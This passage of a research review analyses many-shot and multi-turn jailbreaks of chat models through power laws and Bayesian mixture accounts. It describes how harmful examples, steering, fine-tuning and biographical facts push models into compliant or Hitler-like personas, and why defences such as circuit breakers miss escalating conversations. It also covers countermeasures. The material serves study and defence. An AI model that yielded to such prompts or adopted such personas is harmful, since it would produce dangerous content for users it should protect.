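NLL = C × n^(−s)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C − s × log n

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes (a log-log graph), this relationship is a straight line with slope −s. Its intercept, log C, is the height of the line at one example. A researcher can fit the line to measurements with up to 50 examples, say, and extend it to 1,000.

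The intercept and the slope have very different effects on that forecast. The table shows how many examples it takes to reach an NLL of 1 (a probability of 37%) and an NLL of 0.25 (78%) for three invented models:

| Model | Examples for NLL = 1 | Examples for NLL = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 4, s = 0.5 | 16 | 256 |
| Higher intercept: C = 8, s = 0.5 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Flatter slope: C = 4, s = 0.25 | 256 | 65,536 |

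Doubling the intercept C multiplies the number of examples needed to reach any given level by four, and halving the slope s squares that number. Safety training that raises only the intercept therefore multiplies the required prompt length by a fixed factor, which a larger context window can offset, while training that flattens the line removes the effect of extra examples.

The forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight, and it can't stay straight everywhere. With no examples, a power law gives infinite surprise, which is wrong for any model that could have written the reply unprompted. With enough examples, the curve has to level off, because even a text source that always produced harmful replies wouldn't give one exact wording a probability of 100%.

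### Why constant evidence doesn't produce a power law

The mixture that Wolf and colleagues analysed predicts a different curve. Suppose the ill-behaved component has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and each example supplies 0.5 nats of evidence for it. To keep things simple, suppose also that this component always gives the harmful reply and the well-behaved one never does. Here is the resulting NLL next to a power law that starts at the same height:

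| Examples | Fixed mixture | Power law, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| 4 | 4.91 | 3.20 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 1.60 |
| 64 | 0.00000000001 | 0.80 |

The mixture changes more slowly at first. Once the evidence outweighs the prior, each further example multiplies the remaining surprise by about e^(−0.5), or 0.61, so the surprise shrinks exponentially. On a log-log graph, the curve falls more and more steeply instead of following a straight line.

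One way to reconcile the two is to let later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues did this in the formula they fitted to the S-shaped curve of persona adoption. If every example carried the same evidence, the total would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. They replaced N with N raised to a power below one and estimated the exponent from the data. With an exponent of one half, 100 examples count as ten. They made this change to match power laws that others had observed, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule. It also doesn't strictly produce a power law in the NLL, which would still eventually fall faster than any power of N.

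An exact power law requires the evidence to fade faster, with the kth example supplying s/k nats. The total evidence then grows like s × log n and the odds grow like n^s, so past the tipping point the surprise falls like n^(−s). On a log-log plot, a lower prior raises the line's intercept without changing its slope, and weaker evidence makes the slope shallower.

Alternatively, the evidence may not fade at all, and the power law may come from averaging, as in the pooled retry curves that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, sets out the mathematics for learners in general, from telegraph operators to neural networks. If each curve is exponential but the rates follow a gamma distribution (a common family for positive quantities), the average is a power law when the number of examples, n, is large. For instance, if the evidence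 per example averages 0.5 nats and follows the simplest gamma distribution, the average of e^(−rate × n) is 1/(1 + 0.5n). After 64 examples, about 3% of the initial shortfall remains, compared with about one part in 100 trillion if every prompt had a rate of 0.5.

Novikov also describes how a power law could arise without a gradual change in belief. Suppose a learner masters each kind of situation the first time it comes up. If all kinds are equally common, the share of situations not yet mastered falls exponentially. If a few kinds are common and many are rare, and their frequencies follow a power law, the unmastered share falls as a power law too. The same pattern could appear in a many-example prompt if examples of one kind of harmful request mainly affected replies to requests of that kind.

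Plotting each prompt separately would help decide between these explanations. If averaging is responsible, individual prompts should show exponential curves with different rates. If fading evidence is responsible, each prompt should show a slow decline.

### A scaling law built from Bayes' rule

Instead of starting with a power law and looking for a cause, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, started with an ideal Bayesian learner and worked out what its curve should look like. The learner assumes that one of several tasks generated the whole prompt. A task here can be any consistent pattern, including answering as a psychopath would. After n examples, the expected probability of the next example is

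sum over tasks m of ρ_m × P_m^(Kn + 1), divided by sum over tasks m of ρ_m × P_m^(Kn)

Here ρ_m is the prior probability of task m, and P_m is the per-example probability, under task m, of an example like those in the prompt. The learning efficiency K accounts for the fact that one example may carry more or less information than a single ideal observation. The formula averages over tasks in the same way that Xie and colleagues averaged over concepts. The extra factor of P_m in the numerator is the prediction for the next example.

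In a simple case with two tasks, the bad task has a prior of 1% and the good task has a prior of 99%. An example of bad behaviour has a probability of 80% under the bad task and 20% under the good one. With K = 1, the predicted probability of another bad example starts at 21%, rises to 44% after three examples and 75% after five, and then approaches 80%. With K = 0.1, it takes 30 examples to reach 44% and 50 to reach 75%.

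With two tasks, each example adds K × log(P₁/P₂) to the log-odds, which has the same role as β in Wolf and colleagues' analysis. Because this amount is constant, the formula also approaches its ceiling exponentially. The derivation further requires every example in the prompt to be identical, so the formula is an approximation for real prompts, whose examples differ.

### How well it fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula in a setting where they knew the correct priors. They trained small language models from scratch on artificial text drawn in equal proportions from five hidden Markov models, then showed the language models examples from one source at a time. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the training proportions. The fitted efficiency K was higher for deeper models and for longer examples.

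They compared the formula with three rivals: a power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. They also tried a simplified Bayesian version in which all the tasks other than the true one share a single per-example probability. The errors below are typical errors as a percentage of the average value, for models trained with equal amounts of computation:

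| Curve | Fitted to the whole curve | Predicted from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, full | 2.7% | 18.2% |
| Bayesian, simplified | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |

The formulas all fit a complete curve about equally well. The simplified Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, while the full one was worst, probably because the data don't determine many of its parameters. But given the first 10%, the ordinary power law predicted the rest more accurately than the simplified formula for the three largest of the five models.

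### Suppressing a behaviour and restoring it with examples

Arora and colleagues also used the artificial sources to run a controlled version of safety training. They trained the models to favour one source over the other four, then prompted them with examples from the other four to try to reverse the effect. If the training changes only the priors, enough examples should undo it. If it also changes the per-example probabilities, the model has lost some of its ability to produce the suppressed text, and examples can't fully restore it.

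Supervised fine-tuning on more text from the favoured source mostly changed the priors at first. After a certain amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, but examples in the prompt could still bring back the others. Further training also lowered the per-example probabilities of the suppressed sources.

The effect of model size is unclear. In the initial experiments, larger models needed much more fine-tuning before their priors or per-example probabilities changed, which suggested that safety training becomes more superficial as models grow. But all the models had trained for the same number of steps, which left the small ones undertrained. When every size received the same amount of computation, most of the difference in per-example probabilities disappeared. The largest model had only 114 million weights, so both sets of results provide little evidence about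 models thousands of times larger.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) had a stronger effect. It trains on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. A small amount of DPO suppressed the unwanted sources so thoroughly that examples couldn't restore them. It changed the per-example probabilities as well as the priors, and larger models needed only slightly more training.

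With further DPO, however, the favoured source also became less likely. DPO rewards the difference between the probabilities of the favoured and rejected sources, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. In-context learning eventually broke down, and none of the formulas fitted the curves well after that. The experiment shows that training can do more than lower a prior, but not that developers can do this to a large model without damaging it.

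### Instruction-tuned models

Arora and colleagues then fitted the same formulas to seven chat models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They tested the models on two reasoning tasks, three sets of personality questions and a set of requests that safety-trained models should refuse. For these requests, they filled the prompt with compliant answers from a model without safety training and measured how likely the tested model was to begin its own answer in the same compliant way.

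The average errors ranged from 16.0% for the logistic curve to 16.8% for the power law, with the three Bayesian versions in between, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Errors varied much more between tasks. For the simplified Bayesian formula, they ranged from about 1% to 11% on the personality questions, and from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for Gemma 2B on the harmful requests. The other curves did little better, and all of them are least reliable on the harmful requests, which matter most for safety.

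To see what safety training changes in a real model, researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but its fitted posterior still rose towards certainty as examples accumulated. They concluded that instruction tuning only reweights tasks and leaves the model's knowledge of them intact.

The fitted values don't support such a clean division. For harmful requests, the per-example probability fell from 0.85 in the base model to 0.39 in the tuned one, while the efficiency K more than doubled, from 0.015 to 0.035. On the personality questions, K fell by more than half and the per-example probabilities rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1. Some of this may be an artefact, because the base model got worse at several tasks as its prompt grew, and a change in one fitted quantity can compensate for a change in another.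 The safer conclusion is that instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour but didn't stop examples from raising it.

### Fine-tuning that changed the slope

According to Ackerman and Panickssery, Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning and cleaning the input raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged, so a long enough prompt would overcome either defence. Ackerman and Panickssery's own experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave a different result.

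One defence was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-example prompts full of bad replies, but each prompt ended with an appropriate reply for the model to learn. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. The other defence, input cleaning, removes the special markers that separate user turns from assistant turns whenever they appear inside a user's message. A sender can then only imitate those markers, so the invented exchanges look less like real ones.

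Testing used up to 48 examples, on three sets of harmful answers and one set of insults. A slope of zero means that extra examples have no effect, and a positive slope means that they make the bad reply *less* likely:

| Examples in the prompt | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful answers, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
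| Harmful answers, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Cleaning alone made the slope significantly flatter for the three sets of harmful answers but not for insults. Adding fine-tuning flattened it further and often eliminated the decline. The intercepts in each row differed by at most 0.05 across the three conditions, so adding fine-tuning mainly changed the slope.

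The model's replies also improved. With the longest prompts, two language models acting as judges rated 3–4% of the original model's replies appropriate in the insults test and 54–79% in the other three tests. After fine-tuning, they rated at least 96% appropriate in all four. Cleaning alone raised the share to 99–100% for harmful answers but to only 27–46% for insults.

In Bayesian terms, a flatter slope means each example gives less evidence for the ill-behaved component. A positive slope would make sense if the model had learned to treat a run of bad examples as a sign of an adversarial user. But the model may have learned something simpler, such as refusing whenever a prompt has this general layout.

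Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning worked better than the earlier attempt because their training data included prompts with imitation markers. Without those prompts, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. They suspect that cleaning worked partly because such a small model has trouble recognising unfamiliar markers. If so, cleaning would help less with a stronger model.

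Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary in-context learning in the one task that tested it. The model had to infer from up to 64 examples that it should label the digits in a string of zeros and ones as even or odd, and it did this as well after fine-tuning as before. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests, and its score on a standard conversation test barely changed (7.73 out of 10, against 7.85). The clearest drawback was in style. In long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies in 52–59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18–23%.

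These results are limited by the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. On the first set of harmful answers, where the slope stayed negative, the researchers projected that the fine-tuned model would start producing harmful answers at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. That is four times the model's limit but a small fraction of a million-token window. They expect fine-tuning on longer prompts to help if the problem returns at greater lengths, but they didn't test this.

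### What a good fit can establish

A good fit shows that a model's average behaviour is compatible with Bayesian updating. It can't prove that the model performs Bayesian inference, and Arora and colleagues don't claim it does. A logistic curve, which has no priors or tasks in it, fits the same data equally well. A power law fits almost as well, even though its predictions for very long prompts are completely different from those of the Bayesian formula. The measured curves are too short or too noisy to distinguish between these formulas. Novikov reaches the same conclusion about learning curves in general, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same shape.

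The recovered priors on artificial text are better evidence than the quality of the fit, because the team could check them against the true proportions. However, that text came from a mixture of five sources, so any model that learned to predict it well would have to behave much like a mixture. Nobody can do the same check on a commercial chat model, because the true prior of a harmful persona there is unknown.

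Changes in the intercept or slope don't settle the question either, because a Bayesian account can explain each of them after the fact. A stricter test would fit the formula to prompts with only bad examples, measure the evidence in a good example separately, and then predict the effect of mixing the two. If good and bad examples carry equally strong evidence, a fixed mixture predicts that 40 bad examples and 20 good ones will have the same effect as 20 bad ones alone.

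## Experiments that shift the prior

In the Bayesian account, adding examples to a prompt changes the evidence but not the prior. Changing the prior while keeping the examples the same should shift the log-odds by the same amount at every prompt length, so the model should reach its tipping point after more or fewer examples. Bigelow and colleagues tested this by combining many-example prompts with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads).

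### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues computed a steering vector for a persona by giving the model yes-or-no questions and recording its activations after the answer the persona would give and after the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average of the first set of activations minus the average of the second. Adding m times this vector to the model's activations pushes the model towards the persona if m is positive and away from it if m is negative.

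They treat steering as a change of prior because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as separate directions in their activations. If the hypothesis holds, a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds of a concept, and steering adds a fixed amount to that sum for each unit of m. Evidence varies with the prompt, but this amount doesn't, so they count it as part of the prior. Their full formula is

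log-odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here a is the change in log-odds from one unit of steering, and b is the log prior odds without steering, which is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts. N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they supply. The exponent 1 − α makes later examples count for less. (This α has nothing to do with the mixture weight in Wolf and colleagues' analysis.)

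The tipping point N* is the number of examples that brings the log-odds to zero:

N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1 / (1 − α))

Suppose that b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. These are the resulting chances that the model answers as the persona would:

| Steering term, a × m | No examples | 9 examples | 100 examples | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
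| −2 | 0.2% | 5% | 98% | 36 examples |
| 0 | 1.8% | 27% | 99.8% | 16 examples |
| +2 | 12% | 73% | over 99.9% | 4 examples |

Steering by +2 adds the same amount to the log-odds in every column. It raises the probability by 46 percentage points after nine examples but makes almost no difference after 100.

### How well the formula predicted behaviour

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas. Three represent the traits that psychologists call the dark triad (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism). The other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model had to say whether it would make each of 1,000 statements. The persona's answer was yes for half of them and no for the rest, so a model couldn't match it by always giving the same answer. Bigelow and colleagues tried 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, at 33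 steering strengths, and averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination.

They fitted the formula's four constants to 29 of the steering strengths, each time holding out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicting the results for those. The correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities is for these held-out strengths. For the tipping points, the correlation was 0.97. This is a harder test, because many of the probabilities are close to 100% and any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would match them.

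The additive prediction would have failed if steering had made the model more responsive to each example. The curve would then have become steeper instead of shifting sideways, and one set of constants couldn't have matched every steering strength. The formula also worked on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the correlation for tipping points was lower on Qwen (0.91). On Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples, the correlation for probabilities was again 0.98.

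However, most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the personas and prompt lengths were the same. The results show that the formula interpolates well, but not that it could predict the effect of a thousand examples from a prompt with ten, or the tipping point of an unmeasured persona.

The formula failed when steering was very strong. It predicts near-certainty, but the model's answers drifted towards 50% even after long prompts, as in random guessing. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini. The formula also fit less well, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits the models already tend to show, such as an interest in science. Bigelow and colleagues couldn't explain why, when scaled to the same size, steering vectors built from prompts with several examples worked less well than vectors built from a single question.

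### Whether additivity requires a prior

A constant shift in log-odds can arise without any beliefs. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model whose scores for possible next words depend linearly on the steered activations. In that model, steering multiplies each word's probability by an exponential factor, which adds a term to its log-probability. This follows from how language models convert scores into probabilities and involves no hidden variable.

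This doesn't fully explain the results of the persona tests. Bigelow and colleagues steered at a middle layer, and the later layers could have distorted the effect. A simple push towards the word "yes" would also have cancelled out, because half the questions called for "no". The steering must have affected something closer to the persona itself.

Calling that effect a change of prior is still an interpretation, because a piece of evidence that appeared in every prompt would also add a constant to the log-odds. The experimenters also chose the formula's two hypotheses, the persona and everything else, and built the steering vector from the same contrast. A model with many more hypotheses, such as that the user wants it to play a role, could produce the same curve if they all led to the same answers.

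### Harmless facts that bring out a harmful persona

Fine-tuning is another way to shift the supposed prior. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, working in 2026 at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, proposed that fine-tuning and context add on the same scale:

log-odds of a persona = original log prior odds + shift from fine-tuning + evidence in the context

Their results are preliminary and appeared as a forum post.

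In the first experiments, the researchers did not fine-tune the model but filled its context with questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. Each answer was harmless and didn't name him. They then asked the model who it was, and separately asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored these replies for alignment from 0 to 100.

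Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half of the time after about six facts and almost always after 15. The curve was S-shaped, and the formula from Bigelow and colleagues fitted it well. No single fact identifies Hitler, but a small number that all fit him could be enough if each one is strong evidence. If every fact were ten times as probable coming from Hitler as from the default assistant, six would raise a prior of one in a million to even odds.

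Llama's alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 on five questions as it took on Hitler's identity, but only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. The researchers also report an alignment of 20–30% for Llama after 32 facts, and they don't explain how this relates to the 53. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, scoring 70–80% even though it claimed to be Hitler about 90% of the time.

A later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec provides evidence that a long series of questions and answers does not by itself weaken safety training. Across nine personas and thirteen models, half of the replies adopted the persona after three to ten facts, but misalignment depended on whom the facts described. Models that fully adopted harmless personas showed almost no misalignment.

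### Counter-evidence after fine-tuning

Berczi and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts and tried to reverse the effect by adding ordinary assistant answers to the context, such as one saying that an AI has no body and doesn't wear glasses. After two passes through the training data (epochs), the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and these answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and they recovered only 14%.

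The researchers suggest the prior eventually becomes so concentrated that context no longer shifts it. The results may have a less drastic explanation in terms of log-odds. Counter-evidence worth 2.5 nats would reduce the persona's probability from 71% (log-odds of 0.9) to 17%, but from 99% (log-odds of 4.6) only to 89%. These are relative drops of about three quarters and a tenth, which roughly match the reported pattern, although the published recovery figures measure alignment rather than identity. If this explanation is right, more counter-evidence would still work after five epochs.

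One result doesn't fit a simple sum. After one or two epochs of fine-tuning, the first four to eight ordinary answers made the model *more* likely to identify as Hitler. The researchers think the question-and-answer format, which resembled the fine-tuning data, initially had more effect than the content of the answers. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The model can also learn when a persona applies. In one experiment, the facts about Hitler carried a formatting tag and ordinary assistant answers didn't. The model then identified as Hitler almost every time a new question had the tag, but stayed closer to the normal assistant on untagged questions. Swapping the tags reversed the effect. In a model fine-tuned to adopt the persona only with the tag, tagged counter-evidence cut identification from 60% to zero, while identification rose to 72% after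 untagged counter-evidence. If these percentages come from 100 replies each, as in the main tests, the rise could be due to chance, but the drop couldn't. These models seem to have at least two probabilities for each persona, one for each setting, rather than a single one.

### When no persona appears

Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, produced essentially no shift even with 90 examples in the context. Earlier researchers had used the same sets to study how fine-tuning on narrow facts affects a model's broader behavior. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts didn't point to any coherent character the model had learned in pre-training. If so, the persona's prior may have been zero, or too small for 90 examples to overcome.

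Weak evidence would have the same effect. An ordinary assistant may be nearly as likely as any special persona to answer questions about birds correctly. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the prior would hardly matter. Researchers can't use a null result to distinguish these explanations unless they measure the prior independently.

A person's fame could provide a rough measure of the prior, since a model's training data will contain more about famous people. If biographical facts led a model to adopt the personas of famous figures but not obscure ones, that would suggest that a character must already be familiar from training for this to work. But fame would also affect the evidence, because a model that has never learned where someone was born can't recognise the birthplace as a clue.

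### Persona or role-play

The model may also infer from the facts what the user wants. A reader who tried to repeat the experiment reported in the comments on *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that Llama remarked on the set-up and described the answers as an attempt to build someone's profile. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that adopting a persona from context is "largely role-play". The model may be inferring that the user wants it to play a character, which is a different hidden variable from the assistant's character.

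*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides some support for this view. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the same kind of biographical prompt and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. When biographical facts led the model to speak as a historical figure, the probes still mostly classified that figure's outdated beliefs as false.

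A model can also claim an identity without behaving accordingly. In a follow-up, *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 facts about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. The model introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to say how a leader could silence critical journalists. It answered the question when a system prompt told it to be Voldemort. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed under the same biographical prompts. These comparisons used between 8 and 32 replies per test, and some results changed a lot with the wording of the questions. Even so, a curve showing how often a model claims an identity is a poor substitute for measuring whether it will comply with harmful requests.

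### What examples of compliance are evidence for

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, used harmful requests to test what models infer from examples. They compared examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests to examples of it helping with harmful ones. If models learn only that the assistant complies, both types should have the same effect. If models learn that it complies with *harmful* requests, only the harmful examples should matter. Dai and Patel also allowed for both types to matter by different amounts, with harmless examples either adding to or reducing the effect of the harmful ones.

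Each prompt contained up to 128 examples in earlier turns of a conversation, followed by one of 1,404 harmful requests. Each request appeared with two random selections of examples, and a classifier marked every reply as a refusal or not. When the total number of examples was held constant, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose, so harmful and harmless examples are not interchangeable for these models. Neither type had much effect on GPT-OSS-20B. In long prompts, its results varied with the mix when the harmless examples came from general conversations, but not when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests.

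Next, they kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. The last column below converts their fitted coefficients into the effect of adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt that had none:

| Model | Compliance with no examples | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 16% | 0.96 (not significant) |
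| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% | 1.12 |

Examples of ordinary helpfulness made Gemma and Llama more likely to refuse. With 16 harmful examples and 48 harmless ones, Llama complied about ten percentage points less often than with no examples. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers strengthen the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. In Bayesian terms, their explanation means that the well-behaved component is more likely than the ill-behaved one to produce such answers. But they didn't test irrelevant text of the same length, so the harmless examples may simply have drawn some of the model's attention away from the harmful ones.

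The Bayesian account can fit every row of the table. A harmless example has a likelihood ratio below 1 for Gemma and Llama, about 1 for OLMo and slightly above 1 for GPT-OSS. But nothing in the account determines these ratios in advance, so it didn't predict which model would have which ratio.

The effect of example order is harder to explain with simple versions of the mixture account. With 32 examples of each type, the three susceptible models complied most often when the harmful examples came last, immediately before the request. The gap between the most and least effective orders was about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. If the mixture is fixed and the examples are independent evidence, order should make no difference. It would matter if the influence of earlier examples faded or if the character could change partway through the text.

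OLMo's developers also released versions of the model from earlier stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could see when the effect of harmless examples changed. After supervised fine-tuning, 31 harmless examples would have multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, the examples had no detectable effect. This stage evidently changed what a harmless example counts as evidence for. Direct preference optimisation also changed more than the priors in the small models that Arora and colleagues trained. A formula that represents all training as a shift in the prior would leave out these other changes.

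## When a harmful conversation looks benign to the model

The mixture account says that harmful output results from an accumulation of bad text. This fits many-example prompts, which contain a lot of bad text, but an escalating conversation may contain nothing objectionable until near the end. Escalation is easier to explain if the model is also inferring the user's intent, which is a different hidden variable.

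### The assistant's character and the user's intent

Accounts that call a model Bayesian often run these two variables together, although they lead to opposite predictions about what should make the model comply:

| Text in the context | If the assistant's character decides the reply | If the user's intent decides the reply |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant openly helping with harmful requests | More harmful output | More refusals |
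| Innocent-looking questions and answers | Little change, or more refusals | More harmful output |
| A user stating a malicious aim | Little change | More refusals |
| Repeated refusals of the same request | More refusals | More refusals |

Many-example prompts fit the predictions about character. The sender's aim is obvious after dozens of harmful questions, yet models comply more. Harmless examples also made Gemma and Llama less compliant in Dai and Patel's mixed prompts. Escalating conversations fit the predictions about intent, at least in their early turns, while simple persistence fits neither set of predictions.

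A small calculation shows how an innocent opening could lead even a well-behaved assistant to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Suppose one user in 100 is malicious, and a borderline question is 20 times as likely to come from a malicious user as from a benign one. If the user opens with that question, the probability that they are malicious rises to 17%. If ten innocent messages come first, each 0.8 times as likely to come from a malicious user as from a benign one, the probability after the same question is only 2%. A model that refuses whenever the probability is above 10% would refuse in the first case and answer in the second.

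The ratio of 0.8 is the doubtful step. A user who plans to escalate writes the same innocent opening as anyone else, so an observer who expected such users would use a ratio close to 1 and would not trust the user more because of the opening. The same difficulty arises in the Waluigi argument, which concerns an assistant that pretends to be good. A model might mistakenly treat an innocent opening as evidence of good intent if most malicious users in its training data asked outright for what they wanted.

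### Escalating conversations, read from the inside

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft looked for this effect in a model's activations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it fine-tuned with a defence called circuit breakers, which disrupts harmful replies by redirecting the model's activations on harmful material. The defence's developers trained it on single exchanges and reported that it cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%. But in escalating conversations, with 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful goals, 54.2% of attempts succeeded against the defended model, compared with 64.2% against the original.

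To find out why, the researchers took five successful conversations they had conducted by hand and had each model re-read the final harmful reply after different amounts of the earlier conversation. The words of the reply stayed the same, so any change in its activations had to come from the earlier text. For each model, the team also trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless replies by their activations, using 2,400 single exchanges of each kind. The classifiers correctly labeled at least 99.7% of the tokens held out from training. That figure may overstate their accuracy, because the team split the data token by token, so parts of one reply could appear in both training and testing.

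As the researchers restored earlier turns, the classifiers generally marked less of the final reply as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came with the first restored turn. With the whole conversation restored, the reply's activations were closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the same content, the harmful share consistently rose. This matches the predictions about intent, since the same words look more harmful to the model after an overt request than after an innocent build-up.

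It also suggests why circuit breakers missed these conversations. Circuit breakers act on activations similar to those produced by harmful single exchanges, and the escalating conversations produced different activations.

Preventing the model from using its own earlier replies while it processed the final reply raised the harmful share in some conversations and made little difference in others. Presenting the whole history as a single user message, without the markers for assistant turns, changed almost nothing, and the models generally still complied. By contrast, Ackerman and Panickssery made Llama 3.1 8B much more resistant to many-example prompts by removing such markers. It would explain the difference if models represent what kind of assistant is replying separately from whether the conversation is harmless. Examples of a bad assistant should then have less effect when they no longer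 look like assistant turns, while a conversation that looks harmless should still look harmless regardless of who wrote it. The two studies used different models and measurements, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Five conversations with one family of small models are not much evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifiers may have picked up some difference between single exchanges and conversations other than harmfulness. A control could put a long, harmless conversation on another subject before the direct request. If the harmful share fell there too, the length of the history alone might explain the effect.

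### The same request after more and more examples

A harmful request can look more benign to a model when it follows a series of other harmful requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They put 1 to 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request, recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, and plotted them on axes fitted to isolated harmful and benign prompts. After one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. After 16, it formed a separate cluster on the benign side, and the results for two, four and eight examples fell in order between them. If the model judged requests by the user's intent, the request should have looked more harmful as examples were added. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both showed the drift toward the benign side.

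Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, in which the examples alter the model's activations much as a small training step on them would. They reasoned that one good example might push the other way. Their remedy adds a single exchange to the prompt, consisting of a harmful request and a brief refusal. Its position turned out to be crucial. These are the success rates for prompts with 32 harmful examples, tested on Llama-3.1-8B with a standard set of harmful requests:

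| Position of the refused exchange | Attacks that succeeded | Odds of success divided by |
|---|---|---|
| No refused exchange | 63.5% | – |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 2.4 |
| After the user's request | 4.2% | 40 |

This counts against a fixed mixture with independent evidence, as do the order effects in Dai and Patel's prompts. The model turned down harmless requests barely more often than before (9.2% of the time on one test, up from 9.0%), so it wasn't simply copying the refusal.

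The researchers argue that the added exchange moves the request's activations back to the harmful side, but they measured only the success of attacks, not the activations after the remedy. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so an exchange placed after the request can't change the request's own activations. It can affect only later positions, including those where the model writes its reply. The remedy could work for reasons unrelated to the drift.

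Some of the numbers also need checking. Chen and colleagues give the 63.5% for prompts with 32 examples in their main results but for prompts with 64 in a later test. Their success rates start at 32 examples, where the drift plot has already ended, so they don't show how the position of the activations relates to behaviour at the same prompt length. The remedy also reduced the success of two multi-turn attack methods to exactly zero on all four models and both sets of requests, a result so uniform that it needs independent replication.

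### What a two-dimensional plot can show

Both studies made their plots with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In the Llama models that Microsoft tested, each token has 4,096 activations at a given layer, and the plot reduces them to two numbers. For the original model, those two numbers accounted for only 6.7% of the variation.

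Such a plot can show whether the activations moved towards the benign examples along the plotted directions, but not whether the model now represents the request as benign. Two points that overlap on the plot may be far apart in the other 4,094 dimensions. Axes fitted to harmful and benign prompts will also reflect any other difference between the two sets, such as subject or style. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifiers used all 4,096 numbers, so overlap on a plot doesn't affect them, but they could also have relied on subject or style.

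Another possibility is that the axis reflects whether the model is about to refuse. A safety-trained model refuses most isolated harmful prompts and answers most benign ones, so an axis that separates the two sets could be separating refusal from compliance. In that case, a drift towards the benign side would show only that the model is going to comply.

Models seem to represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model represents harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal mainly at the formatting tokens that follow. Some attacks suppress the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's assessment of harm. If the last token in Chen and colleagues' prompts was a formatting token, their plot may mostly show the refusal signal.

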